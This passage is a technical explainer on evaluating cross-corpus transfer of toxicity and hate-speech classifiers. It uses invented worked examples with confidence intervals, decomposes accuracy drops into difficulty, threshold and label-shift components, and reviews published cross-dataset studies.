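All the numbers in this example are invented. The team has 200 test conversations from each corpus. To keep the arithmetic simple, it labels five toxic and five nontoxic comments in each conversation, so half the comments in both test sets are toxic and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| Trained on → tested on | Toxic comments flagged | Nontoxic comments flagged | Correct | Accuracy |
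|---|---|---|---|---|
| News → news | 780 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 1,640 of 2,000 | 0.820 |
| News → election | 640 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 1,480 of 2,000 | 0.740 |
| Election → news | 690 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 1,520 of 2,000 | 0.760 |
| Election → election | 760 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 1,600 of 2,000 | 0.800 |

The intervals depend on how the errors are spread across the conversations. The next table gives the number of conversations in which the model got ten, eight, six or four of the ten comments right.

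| Trained on → tested on | 10 right | 8 right | 6 right | 4 right | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News → news | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 0.199 |
| News → election | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.220 |
| Election → news | 65 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 0.211 |
| Election → election | 80 | 65 | 30 | 25 | 0.205 |

Because the conversations are all the same size, the bootstrap would give almost the same result as a simple formula, which divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number of conversations. For the news model on election comments:

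standard error = 0.220 / √200 = 0.0156

Treating the 2,000 comments as independent would give a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,000) = 0.0098. Accounting for clusters makes the variance 2.5 times as large, so the 2,000 comments provide only about as much information as 800 independent ones.

The two test sets contain different conversations, so the standard error of the news model's drop combines the errors of both scores:

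√(0.0141² + 0.0156²) = 0.0210

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.041. For the gap, the two models share a test set. If their accuracies on the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on the election comments is

√(0.0156² + 0.0145² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.0156 × 0.0145) = 0.0151

and the margin is 0.030. The team can now report the whole grid, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on news | Tested on election | Drop |
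|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.820 (0.792 to 0.848) | 0.740 (0.710 to 0.770) | 0.080 (0.039 to 0.121) |
| Election | 0.760 (0.731 to 0.789) | 0.800 (0.772 to 0.828) | 0.040 (−0.001 to 0.081) |
| Gap to the target-trained model | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) | 0.060 (0.030 to 0.090) | |

The election model's drop could be zero or as large as 8 points. If the team had resampled single comments, it would have reported an interval from 0.014 to 0.066 and ruled out zero. The team should also say whether it is reporting drops or gaps, since one drop is twice the other while the gaps are equal.

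A real table would average each cell over several seeds and give the standard deviation across seeds. It would also list the reference scores and, as Miller suggests, the number of clusters as well as items. These intervals account only for which conversations were sampled from these two corpora, and a third corpus could give a very different result.

### Signs that something went wrong

Each common failure pushes the result in a particular direction, except the choice of seed, whose effect depends on how the researchers chose it.

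| Failure | Effect | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the target | Target score too high, drop too small | No account of how the researchers chose the settings; a different threshold or number of training rounds for each target |
| Users shared within the source | In-domain score too high, drop too large | A random split by comment; a much lower score on users who are not in the training data |
| Users shared across corpora | Target score too high, drop too small | Many accounts in both corpora; a higher target score on those accounts |
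| Unequal training sizes | Gap too large for the model with less data, too small for the other | Very different row totals; scores that still rise as the training set grows |
| One lucky seed | Target score too high if the researchers picked the best run | A single score with no spread; a result that changes when someone reruns it |

By these standards, Saveski and colleagues did well to tune their models by cross-validation within the training corpus. They don't mention repeated runs or shared users, or describe equalising the training sets. For single replies, though, the difference in size may have made transfer look worse than it was. If their figure of under 1% for news is a gap between models, a model with about half as much training data came within a point of the one trained on news, and equal sizes would probably have brought the two even closer.

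## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

A drop in accuracy can be misleading even in a carefully run test, because the target dataset may be harder to classify. Suppose much of the abuse in the election comments is sarcastic. A model trained on those comments would often miss it too, so the news model's low score would not be entirely due to a failure to transfer.

### Separating difficulty from transfer

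To allow for this, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, split the drop into two parts. Write SS for the source-trained model's score on the source, ST for its score on the target, and TT for a target-trained model's score on the target. Adding and subtracting TT gives

drop = SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST)

SS − TT is the difference in difficulty between the corpora and does not measure transfer. TT − ST is the gap between the source-trained model and the target-trained model on the target corpus.

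In their example, a model scores 90 on its own corpus and 75 on each of two others. Models trained on those two corpora score 80 on the first and 70 on the second. The original model drops 15 points on both, but it is 5 points worse than the target-trained model on the first and 5 points better on the second. A model that moves from the hardest corpus to the easiest might score 70 on the source and 85 on the target. It would seem to have improved, although a target-trained model would score 90. A team that looked only at the change in score would see no reason to label target data.

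Calderon and colleagues measured both quantities in more than 14,000 shifts from source to target, with 21 models and seven language tasks, none of them toxicity detection. They conclude that a large drop often comes from moving to a harder corpus. In five of the tasks, the difference in difficulty accounted for 75% to 96% of the variation in drops for fine-tuned models, partly because the drop is calculated in a way that includes that difference. The figures were much lower for the two sentiment tasks (34% and 27%), which are probably the most similar to toxicity detection. A large drop on a toxicity corpus could easily be a real failure to transfer, and the most direct way to check is to train a model on the target.

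The scores that Williams and colleagues report for tweets to footballers and members of parliament show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Trained on → tested on | Drop | Difference in difficulty | Gap to the target-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers → MPs | 0.654 − 0.576 = 0.078 | 0.654 − 0.682 = −0.028 | 0.682 − 0.576 = 0.106 |
| MPs → footballers | 0.682 − 0.560 = 0.122 | 0.682 − 0.654 = 0.028 | 0.654 − 0.560 = 0.094 |

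The model trained on tweets to MPs transfers worse when measured by the drop, but the model trained on tweets to footballers transfers worse when measured by the gap. Williams and colleagues call the transfer symmetric, which fits the gaps much better than the drops.

"Difficulty" here covers anything that can make one in-domain score lower than another, including inconsistent labels, a small training set and a metric that depends on how common each class is. For example, the annotators agreed less about the footballer tweets, so the lower score on those tweets doesn't prove that abuse of footballers is harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues acknowledge they did not investigate how difficult each test set was.

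In the table, the two drops and the two gaps have the same average, 0.100. This is true of any pair of corpora tested in both directions, because both averages use the same four scores. The ranges that Saveski and colleagues report for whole conversations (1.7% to 6.2% for news and 1.7% to 4.7% for midterms) could be either drops or gaps, but for any given prefix length, the average over the two directions is the same either way. If the figures are percentage points, that average is at most about 5.5 points.

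### How much of the margin over chance is lost

A drop of 6 points is a small loss for a model that scores 0.95 and a large one for a model that scores 0.61. If guessing scores 0.50, the better model loses 13% of its margin over chance and the weaker one loses 55%. The calculation is

share of margin lost = drop / (in-domain score − chance score)

Saveski and colleagues balanced their labels, so chance is 0.50 in both tasks, unless applying one corpus's medians to the other unbalances the labels. The table gives the share of the margin lost under both readings of their percent signs. It gives ranges because the in-domain accuracies vary.

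| Task | In-domain accuracy | Reported fall | Margin lost if the fall is in points | Margin lost if the fall is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations, news | 0.61 to 0.64 | 6.2% | 44% to 56% | 28% to 34% |
| | | 1.7% | 12% to 15% | 8% to 9% |
| Whole conversations, midterms | 0.61 to 0.63 | 4.7% | 36% to 43% | 23% to 26% |
| | | 1.7% | 13% to 15% | 8% to 9% |
| Single replies, both corpora | 0.712 and 0.737 | Under 1% | Under 5% | Under 4% |

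In the worst case for whole conversations, the model lost about half of its advantage over random guessing if the fall is in percentage points, and about a third if it is relative. Saveski and colleagues are right that the model still beats guessing, but "much better than random" is a generous description of an accuracy that could be as low as 0.55.

The forecast for single replies started with a larger margin and lost far less of it. The worst drop in accuracy for whole conversations is at least six times as large as the drop for single replies, and roughly ten times as large when each drop is measured as a share of its starting margin.

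Dividing by a small margin also magnifies sampling error. If a fall of 1.7 points has a margin of error of 1.1 points, the share lost could be from about 4% to 25%. A tester who reports the share should calculate it within each bootstrap sample and give an interval.

If the chance score differs between the corpora, it is better to compare the two models on the target corpus alone, dividing the gap between their scores by the margin by which the target-trained model (TT) beats chance there. Based on Williams and colleagues' class counts, always guessing the most common label would give a Macro-F1 of 0.16 on tweets to MPs and 0.19 on tweets to footballers. Both transferred models then lose about 20% of the target-trained model's margin. The drop is larger in one direction, the gap is larger in the other, and the share of the margin lost is about the same in both, so these scores are poor evidence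 that transfer is harder in one direction.

### When the threshold is the problem

A model can rank comments as well as before and still lose accuracy if its scores shift relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose half of the news comments are toxic, and the scores of toxic and nontoxic comments follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the model catches 84% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 16% of nontoxic ones. Its accuracy is 0.84 and its AUC is 0.92.

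Now suppose every election comment scores one standard deviation lower, perhaps because the insults are less familiar. The model catches only 50% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so its accuracy falls to 0.74. Its AUC is still 0.92, because the order of the comments hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would restore the lost accuracy.

If accuracy falls while AUC stays stable, and both test sets have the same share of toxic items, the classification threshold is probably the cause.

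The quicker check uses recall and the false-positive rate. Moving the threshold raises both or lowers both. In the invented grid for the moderation team, the news model's recall fell from 78% to 64% on election comments, while its false-positive rate rose from 14% to 16%. A threshold change can't cause that, so the model must be worse at separating toxic from non-toxic comments in the election data.

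The more direct check is to choose a new threshold on labelled target comments outside the test set, using the same rule as before, and apply it to the test set. Any accuracy this recovers was lost because of the old threshold, and most of the remaining loss comes from worse ranking. This check is necessary even if AUC is stable, because AUC averages over all thresholds and can stay the same when ranking gets worse among the high-scoring comments that moderators see but improves among the harmless ones.

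Macro-F1 can stay nearly the same when a classifier misses more toxic posts but wrongly flags fewer normal ones. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. As they added nontoxic comments to the training data, the classifier caught fewer offensive tweets and wrongly flagged fewer normal ones, much as if they had raised its threshold. Yet Macro-F1 on the tweets was 0.896 with equal numbers of toxic and nontoxic training comments, and 0.899 with about ten nontoxic comments for each toxic one.

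Saveski and colleagues report in-domain AUCs for single replies (0.797 for news and 0.829 for midterms) but only accuracy for the transfer test. A threshold problem seems unlikely for single replies, because they are compared in pairs and anything that raises or lowers a feature equally for both replies cancels out. A threshold problem is more plausible for whole conversations, because the midterms conversations move more slowly, which could push most of their scores in the same direction.

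### A theoretical limit on the target error

If a new threshold doesn't help, the remaining explanations are that the texts differ or that the labels do. A well-known theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, has a term for each. For a classifier with two possible outputs, it limits the error on the target, with probability at least 1 − δ:

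target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Source error | The share of source texts that the classifier gets wrong |
| ½D | The divergence between the texts. For any two classifiers of the chosen type, compare how often they disagree on the source sample and on the target sample. ½D is the largest difference that any pair produces. |
| Square root | An allowance for sampling error, where m is the number of unlabelled texts from each corpus and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of classifier is |
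| λ | The lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type can achieve |

λ is where concept shift enters. Suppose two teams of annotators label the same texts and disagree about 20% of them. The divergence is zero, but any classifier must contradict one team or the other on each disputed text, so λ is at least 0.20. The theorem makes it clear why a low source error and similar texts cannot guarantee good transfer, since the guarantee also requires that one classifier could do well on both corpora.

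The bound is nearly useless for calculating actual error rates. For a linear classifier with 1,000 word features, V is about 1,000. With 10,000 texts from each corpus and δ at 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 5.6, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 60 million texts from each corpus. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, which make the term larger still.

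Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, identify two further obstacles. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target, and anyone who has those labels can measure the target error directly. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which is intractable to compute for neural networks. A search that misses the worst pair gives too low a value, so the result is no longer a bound. (The proxy A-distance between two corpora has a similar limitation, because a better classifier might separate them further.)

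They list 25 papers that offer bounds of this kind and report that none had calculated the whole bound. They then calculated four bounds on image tasks chosen to be favourable, with the same labelling rule in both domains and every kind of target image also present in the source. All four bounds were above 1, though some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the calculation. Toxicity corpora rarely meet these assumptions because their labelling rules differ.

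### Dividing the drop between inputs and labels

With labels from both corpora, a team can estimate how much of a drop comes from each kind of difference. The method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compares the model's errors on texts that could plausibly have come from either corpus. It needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one:

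1. Train a classifier on equal numbers of news and election comments to estimate the probability p that a comment comes from the election corpus.
2. Weight each news test comment by p and each election test comment by 1 − p. Comments that clearly belong to one corpus get little weight, and both weighted samples now represent the same mix of shared texts.
3. Calculate the toxicity model's weighted error rate on each sample.
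4. Put the four error rates in order and subtract each from the next.

The moderation team's news model had error rates of 0.18 on news and 0.26 on election comments. Suppose the weighted error rates are 0.20 and 0.23. The drop of 0.08 then divides as follows:

| Step | Increase in error | What it measures | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news → shared texts, news labels | 0.02 | The texts common to both corpora are harder than typical news comments | Give those texts more weight in training |
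| Shared texts, news labels → shared texts, election labels | 0.03 | Similar texts get different labels | Label election comments for training, or give the model more information |
| Shared texts, election labels → all election comments | 0.03 | The model does badly on texts that are rare in the news corpus | Collect and label more of those texts |

Cai and colleagues tested the remedies on census data, using models that predict whether someone has a job. When a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of its drop in accuracy on the general population came from people unlike those in its training data. Training on more data from all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented instead, more of the drop came from people who were too rare in the training data, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

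The method only works if the two datasets contain overlapping kinds of comments. If election comments name candidates and news comments don't, the classifier in step 1 can tell which dataset nearly every comment came from. The weights will be close to zero for almost every comment, and the comparison will rest on a few unusual ones. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, can reveal this problem. If 2,000 comments have an effective sample size of 40, the estimates are too imprecise to be useful.

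Cai and colleagues let the classifier use a summary of each text instead of the text itself, such as its topic or the toxicity model's internal features. This improves overlap but changes what "similar texts" means. If the summary is only the topic, an insult and a polite objection on the same topic count as similar, and a difference between them can look like a change in the labels.

Missing information can have the same effect even when the annotators agree perfectly. In another of the census experiments, a model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the fall to a changed relationship between inputs and labels. The researchers had left out education, which differs between the two states, and adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. For toxicity, the missing information is often the rest of the conversation.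 The comment "Typical" may be harmless under one story and an ethnic insult under another. If the model is given only the comment, a difference between the threads will look like a difference between the annotators.

The method works for accuracy and any other score that is an average over items, which excludes F1. It also doesn't separate losses caused by poor transfer from losses caused by the difficulty of the target dataset. Sarcastic comments that any model would miss add to the losses from inputs, and inconsistent election labels add to the loss from labels. The team still needs a model trained on the target dataset to measure the gap due to transfer.

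### Topic and definition as separate causes

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied the same two kinds of cause in toxicity data. They fine-tuned BERT on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled toxic or normal. They then tested it on abusive, hateful and normal tweets from one large Twitter corpus, and on racist and sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's corpus.

They also used a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to find 20 topics in the Wikipedia comments. They sorted these into three categories: general conversation, topics associated with offence (such as profanity, religion and nationality), and topics specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and copyright. They then assigned each tweet to its closest topic. The table gives the share of tweets that the classifier labelled correctly:

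| Tweets | Number | All | General | Associated with offence | Specific to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 65% | 62% | 43% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% | 37% | 36% | 20% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The researchers attribute the differences between rows partly to how the labels are defined. "Toxic" on Wikipedia and "abusive" on Twitter are both broad terms for rude or hurtful language, while the other three labels describe attacks on particular groups. Within each row, the classifier caught the fewest offensive tweets in the topics specific to Wikipedia, where its training data had very few toxic examples.

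The table suggests that the type of abuse affected recall more than the broad topic did. Within each topic category, the classifier's recall was at least 65 points higher for abusive tweets than for sexist ones. Within each kind of offensive tweet, recall differed between topic categories by at most 22 points. Sexist tweets are also more often implicit, so differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between abusive and sexist tweets. In the topic that consisted mostly of swear words, the classifier caught essentially all of the offensive tweets, including the sexist and racist ones. Relabelling a sample of the missed tweets under Wikipedia's definition would show how many were toxic by the standard the classifier had learned.

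Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also tested the effect of topic directly, by removing the normal comments on Wikipedia-specific topics from the training data. Recall rose by 2 to 5 points for every kind of offensive tweet, and accuracy on normal tweets rose by 1 point. A threshold effect would have improved one at the expense of the other, so the classifier had become better at separating offensive tweets from normal ones. In-domain Macro-F1 stayed at 0.89, so an in-domain test would not have shown that those comments made the classifier worse on tweets.

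### What a small drop can hide

A small drop in accuracy is meaningful only if the model started well above chance. When Saveski and colleagues forecast single replies from political alignment alone, accuracy was only about 0.51. That model could fall to chance on the other corpus and lose only about one percentage point, similar to the drop they report for their full model. The full model's small drop is meaningful because its in-domain accuracy was over 0.7.

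Errors that the two sets of labels share are harder to detect. If Perspective makes the same mistakes in both corpora, the gap can be misleadingly small, like the drop, because the target-trained model learns from the same faulty labels. Cai and colleagues' method won't reveal the problem either, since similar texts get similar labels. The team needs people to label a sample of the target test set, and should also score the model against the human labels.

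An overall score can also hide failures on particular kinds of abuse. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier had a Macro-F1 of 0.89 on both the Wikipedia comments and the tweets, yet it missed about 3,800 of the 5,406 racist and sexist tweets. Its score stayed high partly because abusive tweets made up 72% of the offensive ones, and it caught nearly all of those. Offensive items were also more common among the tweets (41%) than among the Wikipedia comments (10%). If only 10% of the tweets had been offensive, the same error rates would have given a Macro-F1 of about 0.85. A team can find failures like these only if its target labels distinguish between kinds of abuse and it reports recall for each.

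## How large the drops are in studies with more datasets

Researchers have tested toxicity models on other people's datasets since at least 2018, so a single result can now be compared with earlier ones. Karan and Šnajder (2018) and Fortuna and colleagues (2021) each compared nine datasets. Swamy and colleagues (2019) found drops of between 2 and 30 points of Macro-F1. Williams and colleagues' drops of 8 and 12 points between football and politics are well inside that range, and Ren and colleagues' drop of 36 points is just above it. The range is too wide to be of much use to a moderation team unless the team knows what distinguishes the small drops from the large ones.

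### Thirteen corpora, one of them about an election

Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected 13 hate speech corpora, kept only the English tweets, and fine-tuned four small language models on each corpus separately. One corpus had no harmless tweets, so they used it only in combined training, which left 12 training corpora and 12 test sets. The table shows, for each language model, the training corpus with the best average Macro-F1 over all 12 test sets. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

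| Language model | Best training corpus | In-domain | Average on the other 11 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | Hate against many groups | 89.3 | 55.5 | 33.8 |
| TimeLMs | Racism and sexism | 87.7 | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| RoBERTa | Racism and sexism | 86.3 | 57.7 | 28.6 |
| BERT | 2020 US election | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.7 |

Even the models trained on the best corpora therefore lost 18 to 34 points on average. One test set inflates these averages. It contains tweets about East Asian prejudice, 97% of them hateful, and these four models scored only 10 to 20 on it. Without that set, the average drops are 14 to 30 points.

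Models did not always transfer well between datasets that shared a topic. BERTweet, trained on one corpus about sexism, scored 87 on that corpus but 52 on another that also deals with sexism.

The election corpus is the closest of the 13 to the moderation team's problem. It has 3,000 tweets, found by searching for the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, and about 12% are hateful. It was the best single training corpus for BERT, with the smallest drop in the table, but the drop is small partly because the in-domain score is low. The election model scored higher on two of the other test sets (77.5 and 78.1) than on its own. A BERT model trained on all the corpora did better still on those two, scoring 84.0 and 89.6.

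The three models trained on other corpora scored between 64.6 and 67.7 on the election tweets, where labelling everything harmless would score 47. More training data did not help much. BERTweet scored lower on the election tweets after training on the full collection of 58,213 tweets (59.5) than after training on one other corpus (67.7). BERT scored 73.5 after training on about 2,100 election tweets alone, but 60.5 after training on the full collection, which included those tweets.

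The most likely reason is concept shift. The election corpus counts hate against political opponents, but many of the other corpora concern groups such as women or immigrants, so most of the combined data trained BERT on a different standard. The election test set has only 59 hateful tweets, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a difference of 13 points is less likely to be.

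### What mixed training gained

Training on a balanced sample from all the corpora instead of the best single corpus, with the same number of tweets, raised BERTweet's average by 10 points. The other three models gained much less, and the set about East Asian prejudice accounts for part of every gain:

| Language model | Single corpus, 12 test sets | Mixed sample, 12 test sets | Single corpus, without the East Asian set | Mixed sample, without the East Asian set |
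|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 70.0 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 62.5 |

For TimeLMs and RoBERTa, the whole gain from mixed training came from that one test set. Their scores on it rose from below 20 to about 50, which is little better than labelling every tweet hateful would score. The mixed sample included training tweets from every test corpus, so these results don't show how well a mixed model would do on a corpus left out of its training.

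Antypas and Camacho-Collados built a small independent test set. They searched for tweets about International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022, and one expert labelled them. On these tweets, training on the mixed sample beat training on the best single corpus by 10 to 25 points, depending on the language model. It also beat training on the full collection, which was at least eleven times as large but had far fewer hateful tweets than harmless ones. The balance between the classes may therefore have mattered as much as the variety of sources. These results are encouraging but tentative, because the test set had only 20 hateful tweets and each additional one a model catches raises its recall by 5 points.

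### Random tweets, where hate is rare

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic tests greatly overestimate performance in real use, because average precision was 40% on academic corpora but only 9.4% on random tweets. For a moderator, this is true whatever caused the fall. But if average precision fell only because hate is rarer in random tweets, the fall is not a failure to transfer.

A rough calculation shows how much of the fall prevalence could explain. Suppose the scores of hateful and other texts follow two bell curves of equal width. Set the distance between the curves so that average precision is 40% on the academic corpora, then keep the curves and lower the share of hateful texts to 0.7%:

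| Hateful share of the academic corpora | Average precision there | Expected average precision at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 12% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 40% | 2% |

If 6% or 7% of the academic texts were hateful, prevalence alone would produce a fall to about 9%. The true share is probably higher, since at least 8% of tweets are hateful in each of Antypas and Camacho-Collados's 13 corpora. Prevalence could then explain the whole fall, and the models may even have been better at ranking random tweets than academic ones. That would not be surprising, because most random tweets have nothing to do with hate and are easy to recognise as harmless.

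The calculation is crude because real scores do not follow neat curves and both percentages are averages over several models and languages. But another of Tonneau and colleagues' results supports it. For most languages and countries, the 10% of tweets that the best model scored highest contained between 70% and 90% of the hateful tweets. Turkish was an exception, at only 40%. Catching 70% of hateful tweets while flagging roughly 10% of the others gives one point on the curve that defines AUC. Joining that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.80 under the lines, and catching 90% gives 0.90. The true area is usually larger, because the curve normally bulges above such lines.

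These models seem to rank tweets fairly well, but they are still of limited use. On English-language Twitter, 10% of a day's posts was 5.1 million tweets. If moderators reviewed only the top-ranked 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most places.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. For Perspective, average precision fell from 58.9% to 10.1% in English but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French. Tonneau and colleagues examined whether the groups targeted by hateful tweets could explain this variation. In eight of the 12 languages and countries, political groups were a more common target in the random tweets than in academic datasets. In 10 of the 12, they were also overrepresented among the targets of hateful tweets that the best models missed. Average precision tended to be higher where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in the random tweets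 (correlation of 0.76).

The finding about political hate is probably the most useful in the study for a team preparing for an election. However, prevalence also differed between the samples, which weakens the evidence from the correlation. India had the most hate (1.7% of tweets) and the highest average precision (42.9%), while Kenya had 0.2% and scored 9.1%. Comparing AUC across the 12 samples would separate the effect of political hate from that of prevalence.

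### From social media to synthetic text

Among ordinary social media corpora, drops can be modest. *ToxSyn-PT* trained a Portuguese version of BERT on three such corpora and on a synthetic one, in which a language model had written toxic and harmless statements about nine minority groups. Each cell gives Macro-F1, with recall for toxic texts in brackets:

| Trained on | ToLD-BR (Twitter) | HateBR (Instagram) | OLID-BR (social media) | Synthetic |
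|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | 0.79 (0.78) | 0.77 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.70) | 0.35 (0.00) |
| HateBR | 0.69 (0.78) | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.62 (0.88) | 0.36 (0.18) |
| OLID-BR | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.63 (0.91) | 0.69 (0.94) | 0.37 (0.20) |
| Synthetic | 0.46 (0.17) | 0.46 (0.51) | 0.42 (0.47) | 0.94 (0.94) |

The average drop is 11 points when a model trained on one of the three social media corpora is tested on another. But the model trained on OLID-BR scored 11 points higher on ToLD-BR than on OLID-BR, and matched the model trained on ToLD-BR. The average drop is 47 points when a model is trained on a social media corpus and tested on the synthetic one, or the reverse.

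The ToLD-BR model found only 10 of the 2,472 toxic synthetic texts. Its Macro-F1 was 0.35, while labelling every text nontoxic would score 0.34. This is an extreme case, since the two kinds of corpus differ in who wrote the texts, whom the texts attack and how openly.

The paper argues that detecting hatred of minorities is a separate task. As evidence, it reports that the model trained on synthetic text scored 0.69 on ToxiGen, another collection about minorities, while the social media models scored between 0.41 and 0.48. However, a language model wrote the ToxiGen texts too, and another translated them into Portuguese. The model may have done better because the two datasets share a subject, a machine-written style, or both. Testing the models on human-written attacks on minorities would help separate these explanations.

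### Do larger models lose less?

Most of these grids use models in the style of BERT, which are tiny by current standards. *xList-Hate* compares them with language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same corpora. It measures AUC, so neither prevalence nor a badly placed threshold can create a drop. The three training corpora are Measuring Hate Speech, a large and varied collection of social media comments; HateXplain, with posts from Twitter and the social network Gab; and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each cell gives the AUC of BERT, then that of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model about a hundred times larger:

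| Trained on | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| HateXplain | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| Stormfront | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.94 |

The average drop was 0.16 for BERT and 0.10 for Gemma. Gemma, the larger model, was a little better on familiar data and much better on other datasets, so testing only on familiar data would have understated its advantage. One would expect some drop in both models if the datasets label similar texts differently.

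The drop also depended on the training corpus. When the larger models were trained on Measuring Hate Speech, their AUC was on average 0.02 lower on four other test sets than in-domain. When they were trained on HateXplain or Stormfront, it was about 0.10 lower. Measuring Hate Speech is both the largest and the most diverse of the three corpora, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and diversity.

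Larger models still failed occasionally. After training on HateXplain, Mistral 24B, which has twice as many parameters as this Gemma model, had an AUC of 0.92 on that dataset. It scored only 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on HateCheck, a set of short test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech models. When trained on Measuring Hate Speech instead, it scored 0.97 on HateCheck.

Relative scores can mislead when the in-domain score is very low. *xList-Hate* measures robustness by dividing a model's AUC on each other corpus by its in-domain AUC. DeBERTa, another small model, has an in-domain AUC of only 0.149 on HateXplain, so its average robustness comes out at 194%, the highest in the comparison. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model ranked most pairs of hateful and non-hateful posts backwards, so something probably went wrong, such as a reversed label. Relative scores should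 be reported with the in-domain score beside them.

Other researchers have tried to improve transfer by generating training data. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write statements about 34 identity groups in the voices of more than 2,000 invented speakers, then selected about 67,000 texts, half of them hateful. DeBERTa-v3 trained on these texts reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks.

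Before building the dataset, they had tested four existing detectors on the same benchmarks. The table gives the highest and lowest F1 of each detector:

| Detector | Highest F1 | Lowest F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3 (HateBenchSet) | 55.5 (Measuring Hate Speech) | 29.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 90.8 (Davidson) | 68.8 (Measuring Hate Speech) | 22.0 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 82.3 (Davidson) | 66.7 (Measuring Hate Speech) | 15.6 |
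| Detoxify | 75.4 (HateBenchSet) | 63.5 (HateXplain) | 11.9 |

No detector was best on all four benchmarks, and some benchmarks were closer to a detector's training data than others. Cardiff-RoBERTa appears to be the model that Antypas and Camacho-Collados released after training on their combined corpora, which include every benchmark in the table except HateBenchSet. If so, its 90.8 on Davidson, the corpus of hateful, offensive and other tweets, is close to an in-domain score. Zhang and colleagues' training data resembles HateBenchSet, since language models wrote both and both cover the same 34 groups. A tester should check which corpora a model was trained on before treating its score as evidence of transfer.

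### Forecasting on Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub

All of these grids concern detection. The closest comparison for Saveski and colleagues' test is a forecasting grid by Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*. They trained models to predict whether a civil conversation would turn hostile, using three corpora:

| | Wikipedia | Reddit | GitHub |
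|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Editors discussing articles | Debates on ChangeMyView | Programmers discussing software |
| Conversations | 4,188 | 19,578 | 898 |
| Share that turn hostile | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Main evidence of hostility | Crowdworkers found a personal attack | A moderator removed a rude comment | Moderators locked the thread, and GPT-4o and people identified toxic comments |

The models estimate the risk after every comment. Yuan and colleagues average these estimates over the conversation and predict hostility if the average passes a threshold. They choose the threshold on validation data from the source. They also train each model on several amounts of data, from 300 conversations up to the full training set, and combine the results into one score. The next table gives these combined scores for RoBERTa-large, a standard text model, with Macro-F1 first and average precision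 second.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Reddit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61.8 / 64.1 | 49.1 / 61.1 | 59.1 / 41.6 |
| Reddit | 61.0 / 65.9 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 58.8 / 42.9 |
| GitHub | 46.0 / 59.1 | 34.5 / 56.3 | 71.1 / 57.2 |

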